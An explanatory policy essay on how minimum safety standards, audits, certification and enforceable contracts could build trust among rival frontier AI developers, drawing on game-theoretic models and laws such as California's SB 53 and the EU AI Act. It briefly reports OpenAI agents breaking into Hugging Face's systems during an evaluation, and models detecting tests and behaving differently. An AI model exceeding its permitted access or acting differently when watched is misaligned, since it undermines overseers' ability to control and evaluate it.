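# How law can build trust between competing AI developers: minimum safety standards, audits, certification and contracts

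## Why rival AI developers distrust each other, and what law can add

A small number of companies, called frontier developers, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Several US state laws define frontier models as those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The main American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. They compete for customers, investors and researchers, and to be first.

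Careful development slows a company down. If its rivals do not slow down too, it may fall behind without making the public any safer, because a less careful company develops the same technology anyway. This can lead to a race to the bottom, in which each competitor cuts its safety effort because it expects the others to, leaving all of them worse off than if they had all kept it up. To stay out of such a race, a company needs some reason to believe that its rivals will be careful too. Law can help provide that reason through safety requirements that bind every developer, outside audits, certification, and promises that carry legal consequences.

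### What caution costs

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three were at OpenAI, gives an early and detailed account of the problem. It defines responsible development as reducing the risk of harm to a level most people would tolerate, on evidence most people would accept. That takes money for data curation, testing and research into social effects. It can mean a weaker product, such as a self-driving car with a speed limit, or lost revenue, as when a company declines to build a facial recognition system that could undermine civil liberties. It also takes time, which puts a developer at a disadvantage if being first brings lasting benefits. An early leader can patent its methods or keep them secret, make it hard for users to switch, and secure scarce hardware, data and talent before its rivals do.

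It is uncertain whether being first is that profitable. Later entrants can build on the leader's research and know more about the market, and Askell and colleagues acknowledge work arguing that late entry is often the better position. Their argument covers only races in which the leader has at least a moderate advantage, but the companies seem to be in such a race. In September 2026 several of their chief executives agreed that AI development needs to slow down, yet ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) listed competition at home and abroad, the profit motive and resistance from President Trump as obstacles to slowing down together. Anthropic and OpenAI were also preparing potentially record share offerings, though OpenAI had ruled out going public that year while it continued its safety work.

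Speed matters in the pharmaceutical industry too, but it has not caused a comparable race to the bottom. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, self-regulation, liability and market pressure make companies in older industries bear more of the cost of unsafe products. They expected those pressures to be weaker in AI because customers cannot judge the safety of a complex model, and much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it. Few laws dealt specifically with AI in 2019. Several governments have acted since, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still found only limited evidence on whether risk management works in practice, partly because of a lack of incident reporting and monitoring.

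In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during an internal evaluation, which is work that competitors do not normally see. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) later examined the incident from outside. In the same month, 1,171 employees of frontier developers published the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They wrote that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI research, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing it. They did not ask for a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace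 automated research* pointed out. One signatory, Danny Sawyer of Google, called pacing extremely difficult and potentially more harmful than helpful. According to Gold's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic responded favourably, while Meta declined to comment. The statement is good evidence that people inside the companies feel the pressure, but weaker evidence that any company would slow down if the others did.

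### What trust between rivals means

A developer trusts its rivals when it believes, strongly enough to act on it, that they will behave safely if it does. Askell and colleagues treat trust as the probability that the other company will cooperate. When companies deal with each other over time, this becomes the probability that a rival will be careful if the company has been careful, and careless if the company has been careless. The second condition matters because a rival that stays careful whatever happens is easy to take advantage of. The confidence a company needs depends on the stakes. It needs near certainty if waiting alone would lose it its market, but much less if it would lose only a few weeks' sales.

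Public trust in AI differs from trust between developers. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) compares public trust in AI with passengers' trust in aircraft, which rests on the technologies, norms, laws and institutions behind airline safety rather than on a manufacturer's publicity. A competitor wants to know what another company will do next, and the report lists separately the question of whether a developer can verify that its competitors will follow best practices and not cut corners. Customers may be content with a model while rivals suspect its developer of skipping tests.

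Frontier developers can mean well and still distrust each other. They have published many statements of good intent, and *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) cites several, including the worry in OpenAI's Charter about a competitive race that leaves no time for safety precautions. Even if every statement is sincere, each company must still guess what the others will do under pressure. In the experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants in a simplified race chose between safe and unsafe development. Their choices depended on the opponent's earlier choices and on who was ahead, and those who lagged behind leaned more towards the unsafe option. Attitudes to risk alone did not explain this pattern. The result is weak evidence of how large the effect is in the industry, because companies,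 unlike the participants, have boards and regulators, but it fits the view that rivalry can produce unsafe choices without ill will.

### Three obstacles

A developer cannot watch its rivals at work, a problem known as hidden action. It does not know how long they tested a model, whether they followed their own safety framework (a developer's written plan for assessing and limiting severe risks), or whether they dropped a test as the launch date approached. Some of this secrecy is legitimate, because user data is private and certain technical details would help people misuse a system. But Avin, Belfield and colleagues (2021) observe in *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* that good practice builds trust only if developers follow it and others see that they do. They add that a company damages its reputation by reporting its own accidents, and has even less reason to report them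 if it cannot rely on competitors to do the same.

Because of hidden information, competitors could not judge each other's models even with full access to each other's laboratories. Developers learn about a model mainly through evaluations, which test what it can do or tends to do. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, these tests vary in quality, models increasingly detect that they are being tested and behave differently, and a failure to find risks does not show that the risks are low. A developer may therefore not know how risky its own model is, unlike in the textbook case of hidden information, where one side knows something that the other does not. Even a rival that is diligent by its own standards and reports its results honestly can be wrong about its model's risks.

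The remaining obstacle is that a company cannot easily commit to how it will act in the future. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025), a paper on cooperation between self-interested agents, sorts failures of cooperation into information problems and commitment problems. Better evidence eases information problems, which include hidden action and hidden information. A commitment problem can persist even with perfect information, because each side may still have reason to break its word. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines an actor as committed if reneging would be impossible or would leave it much worse off, and calls the commitment credible if others believe the actor will follow through.

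Companies change owners, investors and managers, and their market position changes even faster. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes developers that feel pressure to respond to a rival's breakthrough with a quick release and often cut planned safety evaluations short. Together with the experiment's finding about players who had fallen behind, this suggests that a company's promise of caution is least reliable when the company is losing. OpenAI stated in 2018 that if a value-aligned, safety-conscious project came close to building artificial general intelligence first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. Askell and colleagues quote this commitment as an example of how a company might avoid a harmful race. The commitment includes no penalty for breaking it and does not specify who decides whether a project qualifies.

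### Five factors that favour cooperation

In the model that Askell and colleagues use, a company cooperates if it maintains an acceptable level of investment in responsible development, and defects if it does not. Cooperation in this sense leaves the companies free to compete on everything else. Take a developer that is deciding whether to delay a release by two months to finish its safety tests, while a rival faces the same decision. Five things make the delay more attractive:

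- High trust: the developer thinks it likely that the rival will delay too.
- Shared upside: it expects to do well if both delay, for instance because neither suffers a costly accident.
- Low exposure: it loses little if it delays and the rival does not.
- Low advantage: it gains little by releasing early while the rival waits.
- Shared downside: it expects to do badly if neither delays.

The last four factors concern the payoffs, and they determine how much trust a company needs before caution becomes the sensible choice. They can also increase trust. If a penalty makes cheating unprofitable for a rival, the developer has better reason to expect that the rival will not cheat. But a company that visibly loses trust in a competitor gives that competitor reason to distrust it in return. A close race makes matters worse by raising the value of a small lead.

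The model simplifies a good deal, as its authors acknowledge. Real caution comes in degrees, a company may neglect safety without ever deciding to, and vague agreements make it unclear what counts as a breach. They also describe it as an open question whether AI development will produce a collective action problem at all. The model is probably too pessimistic in treating the race as a single round, because real companies deal with each other repeatedly, so each can build a reputation early and punish a rival that cheats. Askell and colleagues warn, however, that very rapid progress would make the race resemble a single round, with little chance to retaliate or repair trust. If the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* are right that AI research may soon be largely automated, the single-round case is the relevant one.

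### Where the four legal instruments fit

The instruments act on different obstacles, and each changes some factors more than others.

| Instrument | Definition | Main obstacle | Main factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum standard | A safety requirement that the law imposes on every developer in a class, whether or not it agrees | Lack of commitment | Low advantage, low exposure, shared downside |
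| Third-party audit | An examination by an outside party of whether a developer's claims and practices meet stated criteria, ending in a reported conclusion | Hidden action | High trust |
| Certification | A formal statement by an authorised body that an organisation or product meets a standard | Hidden information | High trust, shared upside |
| Contract or enforceable pledge | An agreement between parties, or a public promise without a contract, whose breach has legal consequences | Lack of commitment | Low advantage, low exposure |

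A minimum standard means companies don't have to rely on each other's promises. Regulation either removes the option of neglecting safety or makes it more expensive, which is why Askell and colleagues place it under low advantage and shared downside. It should also reduce exposure, since a careful company has less to fear from rivals that must meet the same requirement. These effects depend on detection, because companies can still neglect safety unseen if nobody checks. They are also limited by territory, since no single country's law reaches every competitor. Of the notable AI models of 2024, 64.5% came from the United States and 24.2% from China, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

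Audits deal with hidden action more directly. An auditor sees material that the developer cannot publish, then either confirms the developer's claims or releases the findings in a form that protects the secrets. Avin and colleagues add that people must trust the auditor and that failing the audit must have real consequences. Some definitions of an audit include a company's review of itself, but the definition here requires an outside party because a competitor has little reason to rely on a self-review. An outside auditor can also reduce hidden information by running its own evaluations, but only as far as the science of testing allows.

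Certification summarises an assessment in a verdict that rivals can use without repeating the work. If customers, insurers or public buyers favour certified developers, it also increases the benefits that developers share. Its weak point is the standard behind it. While tests of models remain unreliable, a certificate may show that a company followed a sound procedure without showing that the model is safe.

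Contracts and enforceable pledges expose a company to legal consequences if it breaks its word. A conditional contract reduces each company's risk further because it binds the signatories only once a stated number of parties have signed, so no company has to commit first. Agreements between competitors also carry legal risk, because antitrust law prohibits those that restrain competition. That risk applies to any plan to limit the pace of development jointly, including the one Amodei proposed in September 2026.

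Later that month OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a White House accord on AI, which *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes as a set of voluntary commitments. The accord borrows from stronger instruments. By December the signatories had agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). An auditor's report could give rivals evidence they now lack, if they are allowed to read it. The accord does less to secure commitment, because a company that signed voluntarily can also withdraw.

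## The race to the bottom as a game

Game theory can put numbers on the factors that favour cooperation. In the earlier example, two developers must each decide whether to delay a release to finish their safety tests. A company that delays is careful, and one that releases early is racing. Both choose at the same time, without seeing what the other does. The payoffs below are invented numbers, in arbitrary units, that sum up everything a company cares about. They still make it possible to calculate how large a fine must be, or how much trust a company needs, before it chooses to be careful.

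### When racing always pays

In a prisoner's dilemma, each company does better by racing, whatever its rival does, yet if both race, both are worse off than if both had been careful.

| Payoff to the company | Rival is careful | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company is careful | 3 | 0 |
| Company races | 4 | 1 |

If its rival is careful, a company gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by being careful. If its rival races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by being careful. Racing gains it one unit in both cases, so trust makes no difference, and even a company that is certain its rival will be careful will race. Both companies reason this way and get 1 each, although each could have had 3 if both had been careful.

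The law can remove that gain with a penalty. Suppose a regulator detects racing with probability *q* and imposes a penalty *F*, measured in the same units as the gain. The expected penalty for racing is then *qF*, and care becomes the better choice once *qF* exceeds 1. If the regulator catches one racing company in ten (*q* = 0.1), the penalty must exceed 10. If it catches half of them (*q* = 0.5), a penalty above 2 is enough. A government with few inspectors can therefore make up for this with high fines, and one whose law caps the fine at 5 can still deter racing if it catches more than a fifth of offenders.

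A fine larger than a company's total assets deters it no more than a fine equal to them. Regulators also sometimes penalise careful companies by mistake. If they do so with probability *r*, being careful is the better choice only when (*q* − *r*)*F* exceeds 1. With *q* at 0.5 and *r* at 0.1, the penalty must exceed 2.5, compared with 2 if regulators never made this mistake. With both at 0.1, no fine works, because careful and racing companies pay it equally often. This favours rules that an inspector can check reliably, such as a requirement to run a particular test, over rules that depend on an uncertain measurement of how dangerous a model is.

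Companies can also avoid the race if they face the same choice repeatedly. Suppose each is careful until the other races, and then races in every later round. A company that races first gets 4 once and 1 in every later round, instead of 3 in every round. It gains nothing by racing first if the chance of another round is always at least one in three. But this works only if each company can see what the other did, so evidence about a rival's conduct has some use even in a prisoner's dilemma.

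### When trust decides

An assurance game differs from the prisoner's dilemma only in that a company would rather be careful along with its competitors than race while they are careful. This could be because an accident would harm the company more than its lead would benefit it.

| Payoff to the company | Rival is careful | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company is careful | 4 | 0 |
| Company races | 3 | 1 |

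The best choice now depends on what the company expects its rival to do. If it believes the rival will be careful with probability *p*, the average payoff is 4*p* for care and 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*, for racing. Care is better when *p* is above one half. At 60% confidence, care yields 2.4 and racing 2.2, while at 40%, care yields 1.6 and racing 1.8. Two companies with identical payoffs can therefore settle into mutual caution or into a race, depending only on their beliefs about each other.

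Credible information is the natural remedy because it can raise *p* without changing the payoffs. A promise alone does little, because even a company that intends to race has good reason to promise caution. It gets 3 instead of 1 if its rival is careful. Evidence that a racing company would struggle to produce, such as a clean report from a competent outside auditor, is more convincing. But if an honest audit shows that a rival is cutting corners, *p* falls and a company that had been careful may start to race.

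Penalties also help in the assurance game, and they can be smaller than in the prisoner's dilemma. With an expected penalty of *qF*, the confidence a company needs falls to (1 − *qF*)/2. An expected penalty of 0.5 would change nothing in the prisoner's dilemma, but here it cuts the required confidence from 50% to 25%.

### Which game developers are in

A minimum standard backed by adequate penalties suits the prisoner's dilemma, where better information about a single decision does not change the incentive to race. The same standard would work in an assurance game, but it may be more than the companies need.

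We can't tell from companies' statements alone which game they are in. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* and the chief executives who agreed that AI development should slow down sound like players in an assurance game, willing to be careful if others are. But a company in a prisoner's dilemma would gain from saying the same, because its rival's caution is worth three units to it whether or not it is careful itself.

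Whether the race is an assurance game probably depends on the decision. A company loses little by testing for a few more days and gains little by being the only one to skip them, so that choice looks like an assurance game. Holding back a system that could speed up a company's own research is different, because the lead of a company that didn't hold back might grow with time. Racing alone also stays tempting if outsiders would bear most of the harm from an accident.

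Rivals may be playing different games. Suppose one developer has the payoffs of the assurance game and the other has those of the prisoner's dilemma. The second will race. The first can predict this, so it races too and gets 1 instead of 0. A penalty that restrained only the second developer would be enough to make both careful. But a legislator cannot tell which developer that is, so it makes sense to bind them all. Developers that already wanted to be careful then have a reason to trust the others.

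### Racing to the Precipice

The two games treat the companies as equals and caution as a yes-or-no choice. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) drops both assumptions. In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its project has a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of disaster.

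A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. How it values a rival's success depends on enmity, *e*. With enmity at 0 a team does not mind who wins, and with enmity at 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, a state in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. They do this for teams that know nobody's capability, teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. With *µ* set at 2, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

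| | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows its own | All teams know all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Less enmity between teams makes the race safer. So does a higher *µ*, because cutting corners then adds less to a team's chance of winning. Adding more teams usually makes the race more dangerous.

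When every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader knows how close the runner-up is, and its safety level equals the gap between them divided by the enmity. With enmity at 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70% risk of disaster. A leader that is a full unit ahead can choose total safety. Teams that don't know where they stand have less reason to cut safety, because a small cut only slightly improves their chance of winning and makes disaster more likely if they would have won anyway.

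The paper's abstract states that the danger rises the more teams know, but the analysis supports only a weaker claim. Total ignorance of capabilities is always safest, but making all capabilities public can be either more or less dangerous than having each team know only its own. With two teams and both *µ* and enmity at 0.5, the risk is 78% when each team knows only its own capability and 67% when all capabilities are public.

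The information in the model is about how capable the teams are, so the result is not an argument against letting rivals see each other's safety practices. Trust in the assurance game works by letting each team make its caution depend on seeing a rival's, but no team in the model observes another's safety level before choosing its own. Armstrong and colleagues note that keeping capabilities secret can interfere with building trust. The result does matter for what an auditor should disclose. A report that a rival completed its tests may ease a race, while a report that its unreleased model is almost level with the leader's may intensify it. These disclosures are hard to separate when the tests measure dangerous capabilities, because a high score then indicates both a risk and a lead.

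### When regulation helps a race and when it harms

In a series of papers, the computer scientist The Anh Han and his co-authors study whether and when a regulator should intervene. They use evolutionary game theory, in which players tend to copy others who are doing better rather than calculate the best strategy. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race of many rounds towards a large prize. Unsafe developers don't pay for precautions and move faster by a factor *s*. They also risk a setback that wipes out all their gains. Its probability rises with the share of rounds in which they were unsafe, up to a maximum of *p*ᵣ.

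In a short race, where the prize is worth far more than any income along the way, the outcome depends on two thresholds for *p*ᵣ. Developers are collectively better off if they all develop safely when *p*ᵣ exceeds 1 − 1/*s*, but safe behaviour spreads by imitation only when *p*ᵣ exceeds 1 − 1/(3*s*). If unsafe development is one and a half times as fast, these thresholds are about 33% and 78%. Above 78%, developers choose safety without being forced. Between 33% and 78%, they race even though they would all be better off developing safely, so regulation helps. Below 33%, the group is better off racing, so regulation would reduce welfare.

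The middle zone contains both of the games described above. If the payoff from joint caution is 1 and we ignore the small income along the way, a developer that is careful alone gets nothing, one that races alone gets 2*s*(1 − *p*ᵣ), and two that race together get half that each. At a setback risk of 60%, racing alone yields 1.2 and racing together 0.6, which is a prisoner's dilemma. At 70%, the figures are 0.9 and 0.45, which is an assurance game, but a developer will be careful only if it is about 82% sure that its rival will be too. The prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game at 67%, and by 78% the required confidence has fallen to one half. Liability for accidents, or anything else that makes unsafe development more likely to ruin the company responsible, could therefore turn a prisoner's dilemma, in which only penalties work, into an assurance game, in which trust is enough.

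Han and colleagues also include a chance that unsafe developers are caught and lose their income for that round. In a short race this makes hardly any difference. With the values used in the paper, an unsafe developer needs about 67 rounds and can earn at most 4 in each, so even if it were caught every time it would lose less than 270, against a prize of 10,000. The condition *qF* > 1 fails here because *F* is far too small. A fine based on current revenue might fail for the same reason if a company is racing for a much larger future prize. It also doesn't help if some developers start out safe and then copy their rival's last move, because a rival that was unsafe from the start is already ahead.

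In a long race, the income developers earn along the way matters more, and safe strategies do well. Where individual and group interests still conflict, developers are more cautious than is best for the group, so Han and colleagues recommend encouraging some risk-taking. In both short and long races, adding competitors widens the range of conditions in which these interests conflict.

The warning about over-regulation deserves less weight than the thresholds suggest, because the model measures welfare as the developers' average payoff. It leaves out harm to the public, and setbacks affect only the unsafe developer or, in an extension, the other participants in the race. With *s* at 1.5, a 30% risk of losing everything falls in the zone where unsafe development is better for all by this measure. Few regulators would accept that risk for a technology whose accidents could affect millions of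 people.

### Sanctions, rewards and commitments

A regulator that does not know the risk may punish fast development when it is useful or tolerate it when it is dangerous. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) compares two ways in which careful developers can influence others. They can slow down an unsafe rival, for instance by reporting misconduct or refusing to collaborate, or speed up a safe one by sharing knowledge or staff. Either choice also slows their own development somewhat.

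Punishment reduces unsafe behaviour in the middle zone under a wider range of conditions than rewards do, even when it slows the punisher as much as the offender. But when it slows the punisher very little and the offender a lot, it also suppresses risk-taking in the low-risk zone. Rewards do not have that side effect, but they work better than punishment only when they are substantial and speed up the recipient much more than they slow the giver. Han and colleagues conclude that rewards are the safer choice while the risk is unknown, and that sanctions are more effective once the risk is known to be high, as with new aircraft and medical products.

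Voluntary commitments may avoid the need to know the risk in advance. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) adds a stage before the race in which two developers can agree to be safe. The agreement takes effect only if both accept. A developer that accepts and then cheats is slowed down as punishment, while one that declines can be unsafe without penalty.

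When the risk is low, developers that openly decline to commit become the most common type, so there is no over-regulation. At intermediate risk, the most successful type acts safely with a partner that has committed, punishes cheating, and races against anyone who refuses to commit, so refusing does not bring an easy win over a careful rival. The results are similar whether the other developer or an outside institution does the punishing. However, if punishing a cheat harms the punisher too much, some developers commit and then cheat.

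Han and colleagues suggest that companies could use legal contracts to enforce such agreements. The model's result depends on a penalty for breaking the agreement, which a voluntary accord like the one signed at the White House lacks. The model also has only two developers, so if either refuses, there is no agreement and neither is bound while the other races ahead. With five or six companies, one that stays out could overtake those that have signed. Conditional contracts are meant to reduce this risk.

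### Who makes the regulator enforce the rules?

So far, we have assumed that a legislator can choose the probability of detection. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) makes it depend on the regulator's own interests. In its model, users decide whether to adopt an AI system, developers decide whether to follow the safety rules, and regulators decide whether to pay the cost of enforcing them. The regulators can be public bodies or private audit firms.

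A developer complies if *uxz* exceeds the cost of compliance, where *u* is the penalty, *x* the share of users who adopt AI and *z* the share of regulators that enforce the rules. In the paper's main numerical example, the penalty is 1.5 and compliance costs 0.5, so *xz* must exceed one third. If all users adopt AI, more than a third of regulators must enforce the rules. The expected penalty is again the probability of punishment multiplied by its size, but here the probability is *xz*, which can collapse if too few users adopt AI or too few regulators enforce the rules.

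In the basic version of the model, regulators receive funding whenever users adopt AI, whether or not they enforce the rules. Enforcement only costs them money, so they stop. Once enforcement (*z*) falls to zero, no penalty is large enough to deter unsafe development. Rewarding regulators for catching offenders helps for a while, but as developers start to comply, there are fewer offenders to catch, so enforcement lapses and unsafe development returns.

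Alalawi and colleagues find a more stable solution if users know each regulator's reputation and adopt AI only when the regulator is effective. A regulator that stops enforcing the rules then loses its funding. With funding worth 4 and enforcement costing 0.5, this can lead to full trust and safe development. If enforcement costs 5, regulators would lose money even if every user adopted AI, and the solution fails. Evaluating frontier models is expensive, so the second case is a real possibility.

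The same reasoning applies to competitors. A developer that sees enforcement lapse has no reason to believe the law still restrains its rivals, even if the statute has not changed. The model does not fully capture the race between developers, as its authors acknowledge. It also treats users' trust as a single decision to adopt. *Trust or Check?* (2026) replaces that decision with a repeated game between users and developers and defines trust as reduced monitoring. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (2025) considers whether the press could do part of the regulator's work.

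### What the models cannot establish

These models show what follows from certain payoffs, but they cannot show that real companies have those payoffs. Han and his co-authors turned to modelling because data on the AI race were hard to obtain. Nobody has measured how much faster a developer moves by neglecting safety, and the thresholds are sensitive to that number, so a government could not use them to set a fine. If unsafe development is only 10% faster, regulation helps when the risk of a setback is between about 9% and 70%. If it is three times as fast, regulation helps when the risk is between 67% and 89%.

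Modelling AI development as a race is an assumption. According to the review *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), existing models concentrate on winner-takes-all contests and neglect the social context of AI development. The review points out that companies can also cooperate, for example by sharing safety benchmarks or working together to try to break each other's models. Where the second-placed company can still make a good profit, companies have less reason to race than most of these models imply.

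People also may not respond to risk as the theory predicts. In the game used in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, safe development moved a player forward by 1 step per round and unsafe development by 1.5. The winner received a prize of 100 but could lose everything, with a probability that rose with the share of unsafe choices up to a fixed maximum. The evolutionary model for this game predicts that when the maximum is 60%, the most common strategy is to start unsafely and then copy the opponent, and that when it is 90%, the most common strategy is to start safely and then copy. A preregistered comparison of the two conditions showed no clear difference. The links between players' choices and both the opponent's last move and falling behind are less certain because they came from exploratory analyses.

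Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven AI language models play the same game and versions with three to five players. The models did not share a common strategy, and even those that made unsafe choices at similar rates reacted differently to opponents and to being ahead or behind. Some could state the rules but failed to keep track of the race or calculate expected payoffs. Rewording the task without changing the rules could also change their choices. Pham and colleagues therefore limit their conclusions to the models and prompts they tested. Simulations like these are a poor substitute for evidence about real developers.

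## Minimum safety standards in law and in draft

Models of the AI race assume that a regulator can punish unsafe development, but a law that sets a minimum standard for every developer has to specify what they must do. The laws and bills of 2025 and 2026 differ widely on this. Some mainly require developers to publish information, while one federal bill would make them wait for a government agency to examine each AI model.

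### Four forms of standard

The least demanding standard is a duty to disclose, which requires a developer to publish certain information, such as the results of its risk assessments, but leaves it free to do as little safety work as it likes. If the law also punishes false statements, a rival can rely on the developer to be reasonably honest in what it publishes, but not to take any particular precaution. For example, a developer that used no outside testers can comply by reporting that it used none.

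A duty to write and follow a safety framework requires more. The developer still chooses its precautions, but it must by law follow the framework it adopts. A rival can then rely on the developer to do so, whatever the framework contains, until the developer changes it.

A performance standard sets a level of safety or risk that every developer must meet, such as a score on a particular test or a limit on the chance of a severe accident. It gives rivals a common minimum to rely on, as long as someone can measure whether a model meets it, which is often difficult with current evaluations.

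The most demanding form is approval before release, as with new medicines. An authority has to examine the model first, so a competitor cannot reach the market early by skipping its tests. But approval may not cover what a company does with a model internally, and an authority with lax criteria could require less than a strict performance standard would.

### California's SB 53

California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the law covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, counting later fine-tuning. Its heavier duties apply only to large frontier developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous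 year.

The law targets catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight; or a model evading the control of its developer or user.

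Every frontier developer that releases a new or substantially modified model must publish a transparency report covering basic matters such as the model's intended uses and restrictions. Frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

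Large developers must also write, publish and follow a safety framework. It must describe their approach to ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards they apply, their use of outside assessors, and the risks of using models internally. Their transparency reports must summarise the risk assessments, the results and how far outside evaluators were involved. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, they must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

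Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation. The penalty clause applies only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer has duties under the chapter but faces no fine for neglecting them.

### How a promise becomes a duty

Suppose a developer promises in its framework not to release a model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon until outsiders have tested the model's safeguards. SB 53 requires the developer to follow its framework, so releasing such a model untested now breaks the law as well as its promise, and the developer faces a fine. Falsely claiming that the tests were done is another violation, unless the developer made the claim in good faith and had reasonable grounds for it.

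But the developer chose both the threshold and the test. SB 53 requires it to describe how it handles each subject but sets no minimum level of safety for any of them. A competitor could adopt a much higher threshold, or leave the decision to its executives, and still comply. The law also gives developers a reason to be vague, because a precise commitment is easier to enforce against them than a general one.

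A developer can also lower its own standard. It must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change to its framework, but the statute doesn't require the justification to meet any test. Because the developer can publish after making the change, rivals might learn of a weaker standard only after a model developed under it has gone on sale.

There are good reasons to begin with disclosure and leave developers this much freedom, but disclosure offers little to a developer that wants to know the minimum its competitors will do. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, says legislators may lock in ineffective policies if they act too early and may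 expose society to serious risks if they wait. SB 53 therefore lets companies, which have much of the expertise, design their own precautions, and relies on government to verify their claims.

Competitors also see only part of the information the law produces. Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Incident reports and assessments of internal use go to the state and are exempt from its public records law. From January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report on incidents, but it will contain only anonymised, aggregated information, so developers will not learn from it which rivals had incidents.

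SB 53 does not require developers to admit an inspector or auditor, so the state depends partly on a company's own staff to learn whether it follows its framework. The law bars developers from retaliating against employees responsible for managing critical safety risks who tell the Attorney General or a federal authority about a violation, or about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports. These protections make cheating riskier, because employees usually know when their company drops a promised test.

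### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was stricter when the legislature passed it in June 2025. That version would have prohibited large developers from deploying a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, a performance standard that left courts to interpret "unreasonable". Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that replaced most of it with provisions modelled on SB 53. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

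New York uses the same $500 million revenue threshold as California and also requires developers to publish a framework. It gives them only 72 hours to report a safety incident, and it creates an oversight office within the state's Department of Financial Services. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315. According to the American Enterprise Institute, it centres on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, like the other two laws, and adds an annual outside audit. All three states therefore rely on disclosure and on frameworks that developers write themselves. Frontier developers operate nationally, so they have to meet the strictest version of each duty where the laws overlap.

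### The European Union

The EU AI Act covers more models than the state laws. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and the Act sets no revenue threshold. It also applies to foreign companies that place their models on the EU market.

Under the EU AI Act, all providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, give companies that build on their models information about them, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of open-source models are exempt from some of these duties unless the models pose systemic risk. Providers of models with systemic risk must also assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, maintain adequate cybersecurity and test their models, including by trying to make them misbehave.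 A company must mitigate the risks even if its own framework promises little. But the Act doesn't specify how much risk may remain, so it doesn't set a measurable performance standard.

The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives providers a voluntary way to show that they comply. Signatories to its safety and security chapter write a framework defining which risks they consider acceptable, and commit to continue developing, releasing or using a model only if its risks are acceptable by that definition. They also send a report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. Developers again decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, but the AI Office receives their reasoning and can challenge it.

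OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the full Code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Meta has the same legal duties as the others but must demonstrate compliance in some other way, which makes its conduct harder for the signatories to predict.

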